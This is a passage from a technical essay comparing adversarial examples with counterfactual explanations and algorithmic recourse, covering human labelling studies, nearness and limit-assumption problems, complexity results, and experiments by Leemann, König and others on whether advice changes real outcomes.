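Researchers sometimes justify a small ε by saying that nobody would notice the change. Redgrave and Czajka (2025) tested this in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*. Each of 330 people saw ten photographs of birds in five versions, unaltered and with L∞ changes of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and said whether each had been altered. They rarely noticed the smallest change, noticed 4/255 more often than not, and noticed 8/255 over 80% of the time. They had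 seen examples beforehand and saw the same bird several times, so someone who came across one altered photograph unprepared might notice less.

In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) asked 346 people to rate photographs on a five-point scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real". They tested six attacks that recolour or redraw an image without a limit on pixel changes. No attack produced photographs that people rated about as real as unaltered ones.

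Neither study had people label what they saw, so neither shows which altered photographs are adversarial examples. A person may notice odd speckles on a goldfinch and still call it a goldfinch. A handwritten 3 can also be altered into a different digit that looks like ordinary handwriting, so that only someone who saw the original would know it had changed.

### Definitions that require the label to stay the same

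If ε doesn't guarantee that the true label stays the same, a definition can require this explicitly, as Muthukumar and colleagues' definition did in 2025. It would include only the attacked CIFAR-10 photographs in which people still see the original object.

Applying the definition still requires someone who knows the true label of the changed image. The paper's substitute for the usual distance uses training images of other classes. This is easier than asking people, but it infers the changed image's label from existing labels. The paper also assumes that every possible input has exactly one true label, so it doesn't allow for disagreement about labels.

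Fazlija and colleagues give a definition that is closer to how people label images. It uses the share of people who would give an image each label, and requires the most common label to be the same before and after the change. The classifier must give that label to the original image and a different label to the changed one. They exclude originals with more than one acceptable label, because an attacker could otherwise claim success for moving the classifier from one correct label to another.

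Treating the most common human label as the true label doesn't exclude altered images that have become ambiguous. Suppose nine of ten people call the original a dog and one calls it a wolf. After the change, four say dog, three say wolf and three say fox. "Dog" is still the most common label, so if the classifier now outputs "wolf", the attack is successful under this part of the definition. It seems more accurate to say the photograph no longer has an agreed true label.

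The threshold for agreement matters just as much in the study of digits. Tramèr and colleagues required 70% agreement when they counted changed labels, but only a plurality when they chose the images on which to compare classifiers with people. If 45% of people read a digit as a 5 and 40% read it as a 3, it would have no agreed label under the first rule but would count as a 5 under the second. For the L0 attack, they also report how many digits had no consensus, but their counts of changed, unchanged and disputed labels add up to 107 when they should total 100.

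Their formal definition gives each input a true label that is either one of the classes or ⊥, a "garbage class" for inputs that nobody can label. This works for a square of static, but less well for a disputed digit. If half the experts read a 4 and half a 9, the image has no single true label, yet a classifier that answers 7 is wrong according to every expert, while one that answers 4 is wrong according to only half of them. A definition that allows at most one true label can't represent that difference, but one that recorded the share of experts who chose each label could.

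### Labelling the changed inputs

The way to test whether ε can stand in for expert judgement on a given dataset is to have experts label the changed inputs afresh. They need the full list of classes and the option to answer "cannot tell", an option that most of these experiments left out. Without it, guesses can't be distinguished from considered opinions, and an image that nobody recognises can appear to have changed class.

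Borji has released a test page that does most of this. No participant sees the same photograph at two sizes of change, so nobody can recognise an altered picture from having seen a clearer version. Some photographs have random noise of the same L2 size, to separate the effect of a designed change from the effect of degrading the picture. The test also includes unaltered photographs, which check attention and provide a baseline. The baseline matters because people gave the expected label for only 85% of the unaltered photographs. If an expert can't label the original, failing to label the altered version isn't evidence against ε.

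Several experts should see each image, with no time limit, and the researchers should choose the threshold for agreement before they see the answers. They should also publish all the answers, so that others can apply a different threshold.

Such a study can refute truth proximity more easily than confirm it. One altered 3 that every expert reads as an 8 shows that the assumption fails at that ε. If 100 randomly chosen images all kept their labels, we could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of images would change label, but only under changes made the same way. At ε = 0.4, the automatic method changed the labels of 37% of digits, and a person with an image editor changed 88%. The sample should therefore include changes by someone trying to alter the label, as well as the output of the attack under study.

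The labellers must also be competent to judge. Anyone can read a digit, but most people can't tell 200 species of bird apart, whether or not an attack has altered the images, so a dataset of bird species needs ornithologists to label it.

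## Whether a counterfactual has to be the nearest alternative

Freiesleben's other condition is that a counterfactual must be the nearest alternative. This condition needs only a classifier and a distance, whereas experts have to decide whether an input is misclassified. Sometimes no alternative is nearest, and sometimes thousands tie for nearest, so many researchers accept one that is near enough.

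### What nearness keeps out

In Freiesleben's gender example, the rejected woman needed only €1,000 more to be accepted, so an alternative that also changes her gender makes gender look like a cause of her rejection. He concludes that an alternative that is not maximally close gives only a sufficient condition for a different output, not a necessary one.

In the ordinary sense of "necessary", the nearest alternative doesn't give a necessary condition either. Take the bank that accepts when s + 2p ≥ 10, and the applicant with €6,000 and one pet. A second pet would get her the loan, but so would €2,000 more in savings, so she needs neither in particular. The claim works better as one about two conditionals:

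- If she had had one more pet, the bank would have accepted her.
- If the bank had accepted her, she would have had one more pet.

A sentence like the first is true of every accepted input. The second goes backwards, from the decision to the input. On the closest-world account, it is true only if she has one more pet in all the nearest accepted cases. In the gender example, "if the bank had accepted her, she would have been a man" is false, because the nearest accepted applicant is a woman with more money.

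The example supports requiring that every part of the change be needed to change the label, which is a weaker condition than nearness. Under L1 or L2, the nearest alternative always meets this condition, because undoing part of the change would give a nearer input, and every nearer input has the old label. But more distant alternatives can meet it too. If a pet counts as €1,000, saving €2,000 is farther than getting a pet, but the full €2,000 is still needed to change the label.

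Under L∞, which counts only the largest difference in any one feature, even a nearest alternative can include an unnecessary change. If gender is coded as 0 or 1 and money is measured in thousands of euros, adding €1,000 gives a distance of 1, and so does adding €1,000 and changing the gender.

*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses a definition that rules out unnecessary changes without measuring distance. A set of features is a *contrastive explanation* if changing those features can change the output and no smaller set within it can. Changing savings alone can change the output, so savings plus gender is not a contrastive explanation. However, the definition doesn't limit how much a feature changes. In an example from Verma and colleagues, Alice would get a mortgage with $10,000 more income, and also with $50,000 more. Both change only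 her income, so we need a distance to prefer the smaller increase.

### When no alternative is nearest

Freiesleben's statement that a counterfactual exists whenever an alternative does can be false when features vary continuously. Suppose the bank accepts only scores above 10 and the applicant's number of pets is fixed at one, so that she needs more than €8,000. For any sufficient amount, the amount halfway between it and €8,000 is nearer and still sufficient, so no alternative is nearest.

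The statement becomes true if only finitely many inputs lie within any given distance, or if the alternatives include all the points on their own border. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) guarantee existence by assuming that each feature has finitely many values and that every class contains at least one input.

If savings vary continuously, no choice of rule gives everyone a nearest counterfactual. The original rule accepts a score of exactly 10, so rejected applicants have a nearest accepted input, but accepted applicants may have no nearest rejected input. The boundary point can have only one label, so it can serve as a counterfactual only for applicants with the other label.

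*Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) assigns boundary points to the desired class so that a nearest alternative can exist. It calls this choice "debatable" and notes that one could instead add a tiny step across the boundary. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019) uses a logic solver to check whether any alternative lies within a given distance. Its search returns an alternative and a lower bound on how near any alternative could be, to a chosen accuracy. This result is usable even if no nearest alternative exists.

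#### The limit assumption

Philosophers met the same problem earlier. The *limit assumption* is that as we move to worlds more and more similar to ours in which some condition holds, we eventually reach one that no other such world exceeds in similarity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals* gives Lewis's reason for rejecting it. His example is a one-inch line and the worlds in which it is longer than an inch. For any length over an inch, there is a shorter one that is still over an inch, so none of these worlds is closest to ours.

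Lewis therefore proposed a truth condition that doesn't need a closest world. "If A, then B" is true if some world with both A and B is closer than any world with A but not B. For the bank that wants more than 10, this makes "if the bank had accepted her, she would have had less than €8,100" true, because acceptance at €8,050 is nearer than acceptance at €8,100 or above. The same reasoning works for every other amount above €8,000, such as €8,001. Together, these true sentences imply that she would have had at most €8,000, but the bank rejects applicants with that amount, so no accepted applicant fits them all. The limit assumption prevents this, which Pollock and Herzberger saw as an advantage.

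Stalnaker kept the assumption, replying that in most contexts people ignore differences below some threshold, perhaps a millimetre for the line. For money the obvious threshold is a cent, which makes the applicant's counterfactual €8,000.01. Stored images also have fixed steps of brightness, so the problem rarely arises for inputs stored on a computer. However, the exact counterfactual then depends on the size of the step as well as on the classifier.

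### When several alternatives tie

*Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (2022) describes a common way to deal with the many possible counterfactuals, which is to define the explanation so that only one qualifies, such as the closest. This fails when two or more are equally close. The next table uses the original rule again, s + 2p ≥ 10, and the applicant at (6, 1), with pets in whole numbers.

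| Distance | Nearest accepted inputs |
|---|---|
| L1, a pet counts as €1,000 | (6, 2) |
| L1, a pet counts as €2,000 | (6, 2) and (8, 1) |
| L1, a pet counts as €3,000 | (8, 1) |
| L∞, a pet counts as €1,000 | two pets and any savings from €6,000 to €7,000 |
| L0 | one pet and any savings from €8,000 up, or €6,000 and any number of pets from two up |

The tied answers in the second row conflict, because a pet costs money and the other answer is to save more. Lewis allowed ties between worlds. On his account she might have had another pet and might have had more savings, but it is false that she *would* have had another pet. Stalnaker assumed a unique closest world and treated apparent ties as vagueness in what counts as similar, so that claim is true on one way of settling the vagueness and false on another. The bank therefore can't single out the pet on either account.

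One remedy is to report all the nearest alternatives, joined by "or". Ignatiev and colleagues tried this on 3,755 predictions by models built from many decision trees, using 21 datasets and the L0 distance. The number of nearest alternatives ranged from 1 to 17,697, with a median of 19, and in 428 cases the program had not finished listing them after five minutes. L0 makes ties more likely, as the last row of the table suggests, and a finer distance would break many of them. But each item on these lists is a combination of ranges and may cover infinitely many inputs.

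### Near enough, and other looser definitions

The word "counterfactual" doesn't by itself imply nearness. In *From What Ifs to Insights*, Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025) define a counterfactual as an if-then statement whose "if" part is untrue or unrealised and whose "then" part describes a potential outcome. They wanted a definition that would also suit research on cause and effect. They add nearness only for explaining predictions, where they keep Wachter and colleagues' "nearest possible world".

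#### Any alternative within a bound

The simplest way to loosen the definition is to accept any counterfactual within a set distance of the original, as Leemann and colleagues do for recourse. *Generalizability vs. Counterfactual Explainability Trade-Off* (2025) calls such an input an *ε-valid counterfactual* and reserves "optimal" for the nearest one. If the decision boundary is γ away from the original, all ε-valid counterfactuals lie in a shell between distances γ and ε from the original. The shell may also contain inputs with the old label. For the applicant at (6, 1), with a pet counting as €1,000 and ε = 4.5, the shell runs from 1 to 4.5 and includes an applicant at (9, 0), whom the bank rejects.

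This solves the existence problem for the bank that requires more than 10, because some alternative lies within ε whenever ε exceeds the distance to the boundary. But if ε is too small, no alternative qualifies, even for an applicant who has a nearest alternative slightly farther away than ε.

#### Several different alternatives

If only the nearest counterfactual is given, two nearly identical applicants can also get different advice. Suppose adding a pet counts as the same distance as adding €1,500 in savings. An applicant with one pet and €6,490 in savings is €1,510 short, so her nearest accepted input has a second pet. Another applicant with one pet and €20 more in savings is €1,490 short, so her nearest accepted input has more savings instead.

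*Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (2023) requires that similar inputs receive similar *sets* of counterfactuals. If the bank gives both women both options, each option one woman receives is within €20 of an option the other receives. The set is more stable because it includes an alternative that isn't the nearest.

#### Alternatives that survive retraining

Banks retrain their classifiers, and an applicant who follows advice to the letter may find that the boundary has moved. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, set out a definition for this case:

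minimise the cost of the change subject to h'(x') = t for every h' in a set of plausible later classifiers

Suppose a pet again counts as €1,000, and the bank might raise its threshold from 10 to anything up to 10.5. The applicant at (6, 1) should then aim for (6.5, 2), at a distance of 1.5, although the present classifier would accept (6, 2), at a distance of 1. The counterfactual is still the nearest alternative, but only among inputs that all the possible classifiers accept. An honest applicant therefore has a reason to go farther past the boundary, much as an attacker may do to fool a second model.

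Realism can also justify choosing a more distant counterfactual. Verma and colleagues illustrate a short path that crosses the boundary into a region without data, and a longer one that stays among realistic cases. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) likewise argues that the quality of a counterfactual depends both on how close it is to the boundary and on whether there are data from the new class nearby.

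#### A region instead of a point

Ignatiev and colleagues don't use distance. Their *conjunctive counterfactual explanation* lists the features to change, their new values, and the features that must stay as they are. All other features can vary without changing the new output. Their running example, adapted here to loans, is a bank that accepts anyone who has a guarantor, or who has both a job and savings. An applicant with only a job learns that savings will get her the loan if she keeps the job, whether or not she finds a guarantor. She also learns that a guarantor will get her the loan whatever happens to her job and savings.

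On the tree models this took 2.1 seconds on average and finished for all 3,755 predictions, usually with a single feature to change. For neural networks, an optional step moves the new values away from the boundary, because an input close to the boundary tends to require more features to stay fixed. This lowered the average number of fixed features from 20.6 to 19.3. The gain is small, but it comes from moving the counterfactual farther from the original input.

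### What the axioms show

Amgoud and Cooper list nine properties that a method for producing counterfactuals might have, and work out which methods satisfy which combinations. The two that matter most here are *novelty*, which means that an explanation contains only values the original input lacked, and *weak validity*, which means that putting those values into the original changes the output.

Methods with both properties form one family, which includes methods that return the nearest alternatives, those that change the fewest features, and those that accept anything within a threshold. The printed definitions of the first and last also allow explanations that repeat old values, which novelty forbids, so one has to assume that the explanations list only the changes. If a method must also return at least one answer every time, the family narrows to methods that rank every valid candidate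 above every invalid one and return the top of the ranking. Distance is one of many such rankings. Nearness therefore affects which alternatives a method selects, but does not create a separate type of explanation.

Amgoud and Cooper call everything in this family a *sufficient reason*. Their necessary reasons are parts of the original input where any change would change the output. The applicant's one pet isn't a necessary reason for her rejection, since the bank would also reject her if she had no pets. This sense of "necessary" is stricter than the one in the backwards conditional above, and being the nearest alternative doesn't make a sufficient reason necessary.

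They also prove that no method can always return an answer, use only new values, and guarantee the new output regardless of the remaining features. For example, a stair light with a switch at each end is off when both switches are down, and moving either one turns it on. But "the top switch is up" doesn't guarantee that the light is on, because the light is also off when both switches are up. So a method that always returns an answer using only new values must sometimes return one that works only if the other features stay the same, whether it picks the nearest alternative or a more distant one.

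### What the hardness results show

Checking that an alternative is the nearest one is much harder than checking that an input is an alternative. Amgoud and Cooper show that, for a classifier written as a logical formula over n yes-or-no features, checking an alternative takes time proportional to n. Checking an ε-alternative takes little longer, because it only adds a distance calculation. Checking that an alternative is nearest is co-NP-complete. Anyone who finds a nearer one can refute the claim at once, but nobody knows a fast general way to confirm it.

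They also say that one can check in time proportional to n whether a smaller set of the changed features would be enough. That looks wrong, since two features may have no effect separately but change the output together, so one may have to try every combination. Finding a change with no such smaller set is more manageable. Their paper and that of Ignatiev and colleagues both give methods that need roughly one solver call per feature, though each call may be slow.

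Artelt and colleagues survey how hard it is to decide whether an alternative with the desired output exists within a given distance of the input. This problem can be solved quickly for a single decision tree or a linear classifier, but it is NP-complete for standard neural networks, so a fast method for all cases would imply P = NP. The difficulty can also depend on how distance is measured. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) studies classifiers that label an input by its most similar training examples. According to the survey, the problem can be solved quickly for these classifiers under L2 with continuous features, but is NP-complete under L1.

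The survey's question already uses a bound on distance, so accepting a counterfactual that is near enough, rather than the nearest, doesn't avoid the difficulty. Amgoud and Cooper find that even producing one alternative, at any distance, is NP-hard for general logical formulas.

#### Why approximation is hard

Artelt and colleagues add a stronger theorem about minimising Wachter and colleagues' objective, which is the squared error in the output plus a weighted penalty for the change. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of 2^p(n) of the minimum, where n is the size of the model and p is any polynomial. They prove this for networks with one hidden layer, sums of decision trees and nearest-neighbour models, all with yes-or-no inputs.

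The proof starts from a standard hard problem, 3-SAT. Its input is a list of conditions such as "not A, or B, or not C", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every condition holds. Artelt and colleagues build a network that outputs 0 if its input solves the problem and at least M otherwise, with

M = √(2^p(n) · θ) + 1

where θ is the largest possible cost of a change. They then ask for a counterfactual with output 0. If the problem has a solution, the best value of the objective is at most θ, so the algorithm must return a value of at most 2^p(n) · θ = (M − 1)². An output of M or more would add at least M² in squared error alone. The algorithm must therefore find an input with output 0, which solves the 3-SAT problem.

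The hard part is reaching the desired output at all, and nearness plays no role. If distance is the number of yes-or-no features changed, it can't account for the exponential factor. With 100 features, every alternative changes between 1 and 100 of them, so none is more than 100 times as far away as the nearest. The survey reports an earlier result by Weng and colleagues that does concern distance. For a network with n neurons, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an alternative within roughly ln n times the smallest L1 distance, again unless P = NP.

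Artelt and colleagues suggest that it may be reasonable to accept a counterfactual with reasonable properties instead of looking for the closest one. Their theorem does little to support this, because in the cases used to prove it, finding any counterfactual with the desired output is as hard as finding the closest. Better reasons are that heuristic searches often return useful explanations without finding the optimum, as they observe, and that it is easier to check whether a counterfactual gives the desired output than whether it is the closest. The complexity results all concern the worst case and have little bearing on continuous features.

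### If counterfactuals also have a bound

If a counterfactual only has to lie within the same ε as an adversarial example, the only difference between them is that an adversarial example must be misclassified. A smaller ε for counterfactuals would exclude some adversarial examples, but only because the two thresholds were set differently.

A bound on the distance also allows unnecessary changes again. If a pet counts as €1,000, the input (7, 2) is at a distance of 2 from (6, 1), and the bank accepts it even though €7,000 is too little to be creditworthy. An attacker can use this input, but as an explanation, "€1,000 more and another pet" has the same fault as the change of gender, because the extra pet alone would have been enough.

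It seems better to require that an explanation contain no idle change, meaning that restoring any of the changed features to their old values, separately or together, would lose the new output. If there are any alternatives, at least one meets this condition, because we can take any alternative and restore features until no more can be restored without losing the new output. An explanation meant to survive retraining can meet it too, if the test covers every classifier the explanation should survive. At (6.5, 2), the extra €500 is idle for the present bank but not for one that requires 10.5.

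The condition still allows Alice's extra $50,000. Extending it to amounts, so that no feature could be moved even partly back to its original value, would again leave no counterfactual for the bank that requires more than 10. The condition is also less useful for images, where a single pixel rarely means anything, and it doesn't completely separate counterfactuals from adversarial examples, since (6, 2) has no idle change and is still adversarial. But it does ensure that not every adversarial example counts as a counterfactual. Nearness does the same in Freiesleben's account, but this condition doesn't require a nearest input to exist.

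## Whether the method or the model makes a counterfactual adversarial

Suppose the applicant with €6,000 and one pet asks the bank how she could get a loan, and the counterfactual it gives her is to get a second pet. She gets one and applies again. The model now recommends acceptance, but a loan officer looks at her savings and turns her down. The bank could prevent this by changing either the method that searches for counterfactuals or the model.

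### Advice that has to convince a person

Leemann and colleagues think this situation is common in Europe. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal effects. They therefore assume that a model scores each application and that a panel of experts then decides. They write the panel's decision as

y(x) = g(x, f(x))

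so the experts see both the application and the model's output. Ideally the bank would ask the experts what an applicant should change. But experts judge whole cases and can't easily state a threshold for each feature, because the features interact. The advice has to come from the model, which only approximates the experts.

Their definitions keep most of Freiesleben's vocabulary.

| | Distance | Output | True label |
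|---|---|---|---|
| Freiesleben's counterfactual | smallest possible | f(x') ≠ f(x) | no condition |
| Recourse | below ε | f(x') ≠ f(x) | no condition |
| Adversarial example | below ε | f(x') ≠ f(x) | f(x') ≠ y(x') |
| Non-adversarial recourse | below ε | f(x') ≠ f(x) | f(x') = y(x') |

They still require recourse to be close to the original, but it need not be the closest alternative, because advice can be valid without asking for the smallest change. With ε = 4.5, the applicant's recourse includes (6, 2), (8, 1) and (9, 1), but only (9, 1) is non-adversarial. They also mention a target label in their definition of recourse, but require only that the output change. That is enough for a bank that either accepts or rejects, but a bank that also offers premium loans would need to add the condition f(x') = t.

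### Six methods and a simulated panel

Leemann and colleagues tested how often advice changes the experts' decision as well as the model's. They used four datasets: law school admissions, German Credit, COMPAS, and HELOC (applications for home-equity credit).

They had no real experts, so they simulated a panel. They set aside part of the training data and chose a few features that seemed relevant. To judge a case, the panel found the five most similar cases in that part, comparing only the chosen features, and took a majority vote among them. The panel labelled the rest of the training data this way, and they trained a small neural network on those labels using all the features.

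| Data | Features the model uses | Features the panel uses |
|---|---|---|
| Law school | 4 | 2 |
| German Credit | 19 | 5 |
| COMPAS | 5 | 3 |
| HELOC | 22 | 9 |

Three of the six methods they compared were designed to give advice: Wachter and colleagues' search, DiCE and Actionable Recourse. DiCE looks for several different counterfactuals, and the researchers picked one of them at random. Actionable Recourse searches a grid of permitted changes. The other three methods were attacks: Carlini and Wagner's, DeepFool and projected gradient descent (PGD).

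If the panel rejects someone who followed the advice, she may go further in the same direction and try again. Each retry lengthens the change by 10%, so after r retries she is at

x + 1.1ʳ(x' − x)

and after five she has gone 1.61 times as far as the original advice. Suppose the bank had told our applicant to save €2,000 more. She would have €8,000 at first, €8,928 after four retries and €9,221 after five, when the experts would finally accept her. If the bank had told her to get another pet, five retries would give her 1.61 extra pets and no more savings.

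DiCE and PGD usually had the highest success rates with the panel. Carlini and Wagner's attack and DeepFool also often did better than Wachter and colleagues' search. On these tables, then, methods designed to fool a classifier often produced more reliable advice than the standard method for explaining one, though the changes they recommended were usually larger.

### Why the cheapest advice is the riskiest

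A search for the smallest change that alters the model's answer leaves the applicant at the model's boundary. She can then lose the loan if the experts disagree even slightly with the model. Suppose the experts use the same score as the model, but their threshold differs from the model's by a normally distributed random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An applicant exactly at the model's threshold convinces them half the time. One point past it, she convinces them 84% of the time, and two points past it, 98%.

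Minimising the size of the change also affects its direction. The search favours the direction in which the model's score rises fastest relative to the size of the change, so it favours any feature that the model overweights. Going further in that direction doesn't help if the experts ignore the feature, as they do with pets.

PGD searches for the worst output within a fixed distance, so nothing makes it stop at the boundary. Leemann and colleagues likewise attribute the attacks' success to how far they move the input. This explanation fits DeepFool less well, because DeepFool also searches for the nearest alternative and oversteps the boundary by only 2%. For linear models, it even has the same solution as Wachter and colleagues' search in the limit. Some of the difference may come from the settings, because Leemann and colleagues fixed the weight on distance at 0.1 instead of adjusting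 it until the output changed. If the target score was exactly on the boundary, such a search can end slightly short of it, so following some of the advice may not even have changed the model's output.

The experiment also didn't compare the methods at equal cost. We therefore can't tell whether the attacks chose better directions or just went further.

### Changing the distance or the model

To see whether a better distance would help, Leemann and colleagues first analysed a linear model in which the irrelevant features have a true coefficient of zero. Noise in the data gives these features small coefficients anyway, so the size of an estimated coefficient β̂ᵢ indicates how likely feature i is to be relevant. Call that probability pᵢ. If the cost of a change δ is Σ sᵢδᵢ², the cheapest change to each feature is proportional to β̂ᵢ/sᵢ. They want as much of the change as possible to fall on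 relevant features, relative to its L2 length. The best weights are then

sᵢ = |β̂ᵢ| / pᵢ

which makes the size of each feature's change proportional to pᵢ.

In the experiments, these weights helped a little with most methods. They didn't help Carlini and Wagner's attack on German Credit or HELOC, and the differences for DiCE on the law school data were not statistically significant. The weights would not solve the problem with the bank that counts pets. The bank's model has coefficients of 1 for savings and 2 for pets, so this procedure would rate pets at least as likely to be relevant as savings. It can play down features that the model picked up from noise, but it gives features with large coefficients a high probability of relevance.

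Changing the model had a larger effect. Leemann and colleagues flipped a random 25% of the training labels and compared logistic regression models trained with and without the flips. Accuracy fell by only 1.5% to 5%, which they attribute to noise already in the data. Another likely reason is that random flips at this rate don't change which label is more common at any given point, so the ideal boundary stays where it was. Even so, across datasets and methods, people needed fewer retries when they followed advice from the more accurate models.

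Adversarial training, with changes of up to 0.2 in each standardised feature, made the advice much less adversarial on the law school data. It helped less on the other datasets, though most methods still improved. In this comparison, Carlini and Wagner's attack on COMPAS convinced the panel on the first try every time, even though it is designed to find adversarial examples.

Leemann and colleagues conclude that an accurate and robust model matters more than the distance function. Their tests seem to support this, but all the methods they tested use the model to choose which direction to move the input, so the tests can't show what a method could do with other information.

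### What a simulated panel leaves out

Studies of altered images have used labels from real people, but here a formula determines the true labels. The researchers decided which features count, so they also decided which advice would be adversarial. For COMPAS, the panel's three features include whether the defendant reoffended in the following two years, which no expert could know at the time of the decision.

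The simulated panel also votes without seeing the model's output, although the experts in the scenario do see it. Real experts might defer to the model, and bad advice would then succeed more often. Five neighbours always produce a majority, so the panel has no way to flag an application that makes no sense.

The panel sees only the numbers on a form, so it may accept an applicant who has raised one of those numbers without becoming more likely to repay.

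### Advice that changes the outcome

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, which Freiesleben wrote with Gunnar König and Moritz Grosse-Wentrup, aims at the outcome itself. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, set it beside two older kinds of advice:

- A counterfactual explanation is the cheapest x' with f(x') = 1.
- Causal recourse is the cheapest action a with P(f(X') = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ q.
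- Improvement-focused recourse is the cheapest action a with P(Y' = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ q.

Here 1 is the favourable label, q is the required confidence, and X' and Y' are the person's features and true outcome after she acts. The term do(a) means that the action sets some features and everything they cause changes with them. Causal recourse accounts for these effects, but its target is still the model's output.

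The improvement-focused method would recommend that our applicant save €3,000 rather than get another pet, because another pet doesn't make anyone more likely to repay. It can avoid the bank classifier's mistake because it uses a causal model, which the classifier lacks.

An earlier version of the proposal required both a better prediction and a better outcome. The ICR paper drops the requirement for a better prediction. That requirement is redundant if improvement already leads to acceptance. If it doesn't, the requirement would rule out a possibly easier way to become qualified, merely because the model's prediction wouldn't reflect the improvement.

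Applicants still want to know whether the bank will accept them. Suppose the bank accepts scores above t, and the predictor is accurate enough after the action that a person's average score equals γ, her chance of a good outcome. Let η be her chance of acceptance. Scores are at most 1 if the bank accepts her and at most t if it doesn't, so

γ ≤ η + (1 − η)t

and therefore η ≥ (γ − t)/(1 − t). With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, she has at least a 90% chance of acceptance.

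The paper tested the methods on four simulated problems with known causes, using 200 people in each of ten runs. The table compares counterfactual explanations with the individualised version of ICR at q = 0.95. "Refit" is the share accepted by other models trained on the same data.

| Problem | Improved: counterfactual | Improved: ICR | Refit: counterfactual | Refit: ICR | Cost: counterfactual | Cost: ICR |
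|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three features, all causes | 41% | 95% | 60% | 99% | 3.08 | 4.08 |
| Three features, one an effect | 17% | 96% | 67% | 98% | 2.28 | 3.32 |
| Programming skill | 0% | 98% | 76% | 98% | 1.34 | 11.23 |
| Covid risk | 0% | 95% | 100% | 95% | 0.60 | 1.97 |

The first row shows the risk of stopping at the boundary. Every feature is a cause, so nobody can game the model, but the lowest-cost change takes people only to where the model's predicted probability of a good outcome is about 50%. In the third row, the problem is which features change. Counterfactuals called for polishing GitHub profiles, for instance by adding more commits (saved changes to code), which made nobody a better programmer, whereas ICR called for a degree or more experience. The gap in cost depends on the weights the researchers chose, which are 5 for one step of education and 0.0001 for a commit.

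When counterfactual advice was followed, other models gave the intended outcome at least 60% of the time in every row, and always for Covid risk, so the paper overstates its result in calling this "unlikely". Retraining on the same data also doesn't reveal when advice exploits a stable pattern.

Retraining the model on people who followed the advice can expose advice that changes the prediction but not the outcome, as in the earlier example of people who treat their Covid symptoms. König and colleagues prove that advice remains valid after retraining if, once a person's new features are known, knowing which action she took doesn't help predict her outcome. This condition can fail if the action changes an effect of the outcome, such as commits, or if the choice of action depended on such an effect. ICR acts only on causes of the outcome, and its advice stayed valid in a wide range of simulated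 settings.

All this requires causal knowledge that is rarely available. The individualised version needs a full causal model, and the simpler version needs a causal graph and only works if there are no hidden common causes. The experiments assumed that this knowledge was correct.

In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) use causal knowledge to change the model as well. Their advice still maximises the model's score minus the cost of acting. They work out how following the advice changes the features and the true outcome, retrain the model on the result, and repeat. They prove that this process settles on a stable model if people don't respond too strongly to the advice. On partly simulated and real credit data, the resulting models gave people less reason to game features that don't affect the outcome.

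### Counterfactuals connected to real cases

A simpler remedy uses only the training data. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) warns about counterfactuals that exist only because of a quirk in the classifier. In one illustration, a model built from three decision trees separates red points from blue ones, but also labels as red a small square in the middle of the blue region, where there are no red training points. A counterfactual search that starts nearby may land in that square.

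A counterfactual x' is called *justified* if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training input with the same output, without crossing a decision boundary. The test is to sample many points and check whether a chain of short steps connects x' to such an input.

Across five combinations of data and classifier, between 29% and 81% of inputs had unjustified counterfactuals nearby. Laugel and colleagues then ran three explanation methods on inputs where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. Between 63% and 100% of the counterfactuals these methods produced were justified. The 63% comes from a dataset of iris flowers, where the reported average risk is so small that it is hard to see how any input qualified for the test. A method that maximises the classifier's confidence did slightly better than one that minimises L2 distance, perhaps because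 its counterfactuals are further from the original input. This again suggests that choosing the nearest alternative is risky.

Justification doesn't rule out adversarial examples, though, because the definition excludes counterfactuals in isolated pockets but not those caused by a misplaced boundary. Our bank accepts everyone with s + 2p ≥ 10, and if both features vary continuously, these inputs form a single connected region. A path within it therefore connects (6, 2) to any customer whom the bank rightly accepted, so the advice to get a pet is justified. The same is true of every linear classifier with two labels, and Laugel and colleagues note that logistic regression has no unjustified counterfactuals. They also mention early experiments suggesting that adversarial examples satisfy their definition.

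### Training the model on its own counterfactuals

Altmeyer and colleagues change the model by using counterfactuals during training. In each round, they take some training inputs and choose another label at random for each. They then search step by step for an input that the current model gives that label, and they use each search twice.

The end point is the counterfactual. The training loss compares it with a real training example of the target label and penalises the model for scoring the counterfactual higher for that label. Over time, this should move counterfactuals closer to real cases.

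The adversarial example is the last point on the path where every feature is still within ε of its starting value. The model is trained to give this example the original label.

Defining adversarial examples by the size of the change is more practical here than Freiesleben's definition by misclassification, because no expert could label thousands of new inputs in every round. But this relies on the true label staying the same within ε. If ε were large enough to include the step from (6, 1) to (9, 1), training could teach the bank to reject an applicant who had saved enough.

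They compared the results with those of an ordinary network on nine datasets, four of them artificial. The first two columns show how much more plausible the counterfactuals became, measured by their average distance from real examples of the target label and by the difference between the distributions of the counterfactuals and those examples. The last column shows how much smaller the changes to the input became when some features, such as age, had to stay fixed. A negative number means the result got worse.

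| Data | Distance from real examples | Difference in distribution | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0% (not significant) | 34% | 4% (not significant) |
| California housing | 11% | 63% | 44% |
| Credit card customers | 10% | 50% | −18% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11% | 25% | 66% |
| MNIST digits | 6% | −70% (not significant) | −35% |
| Average of all nine | 16% | 25% | 18% |

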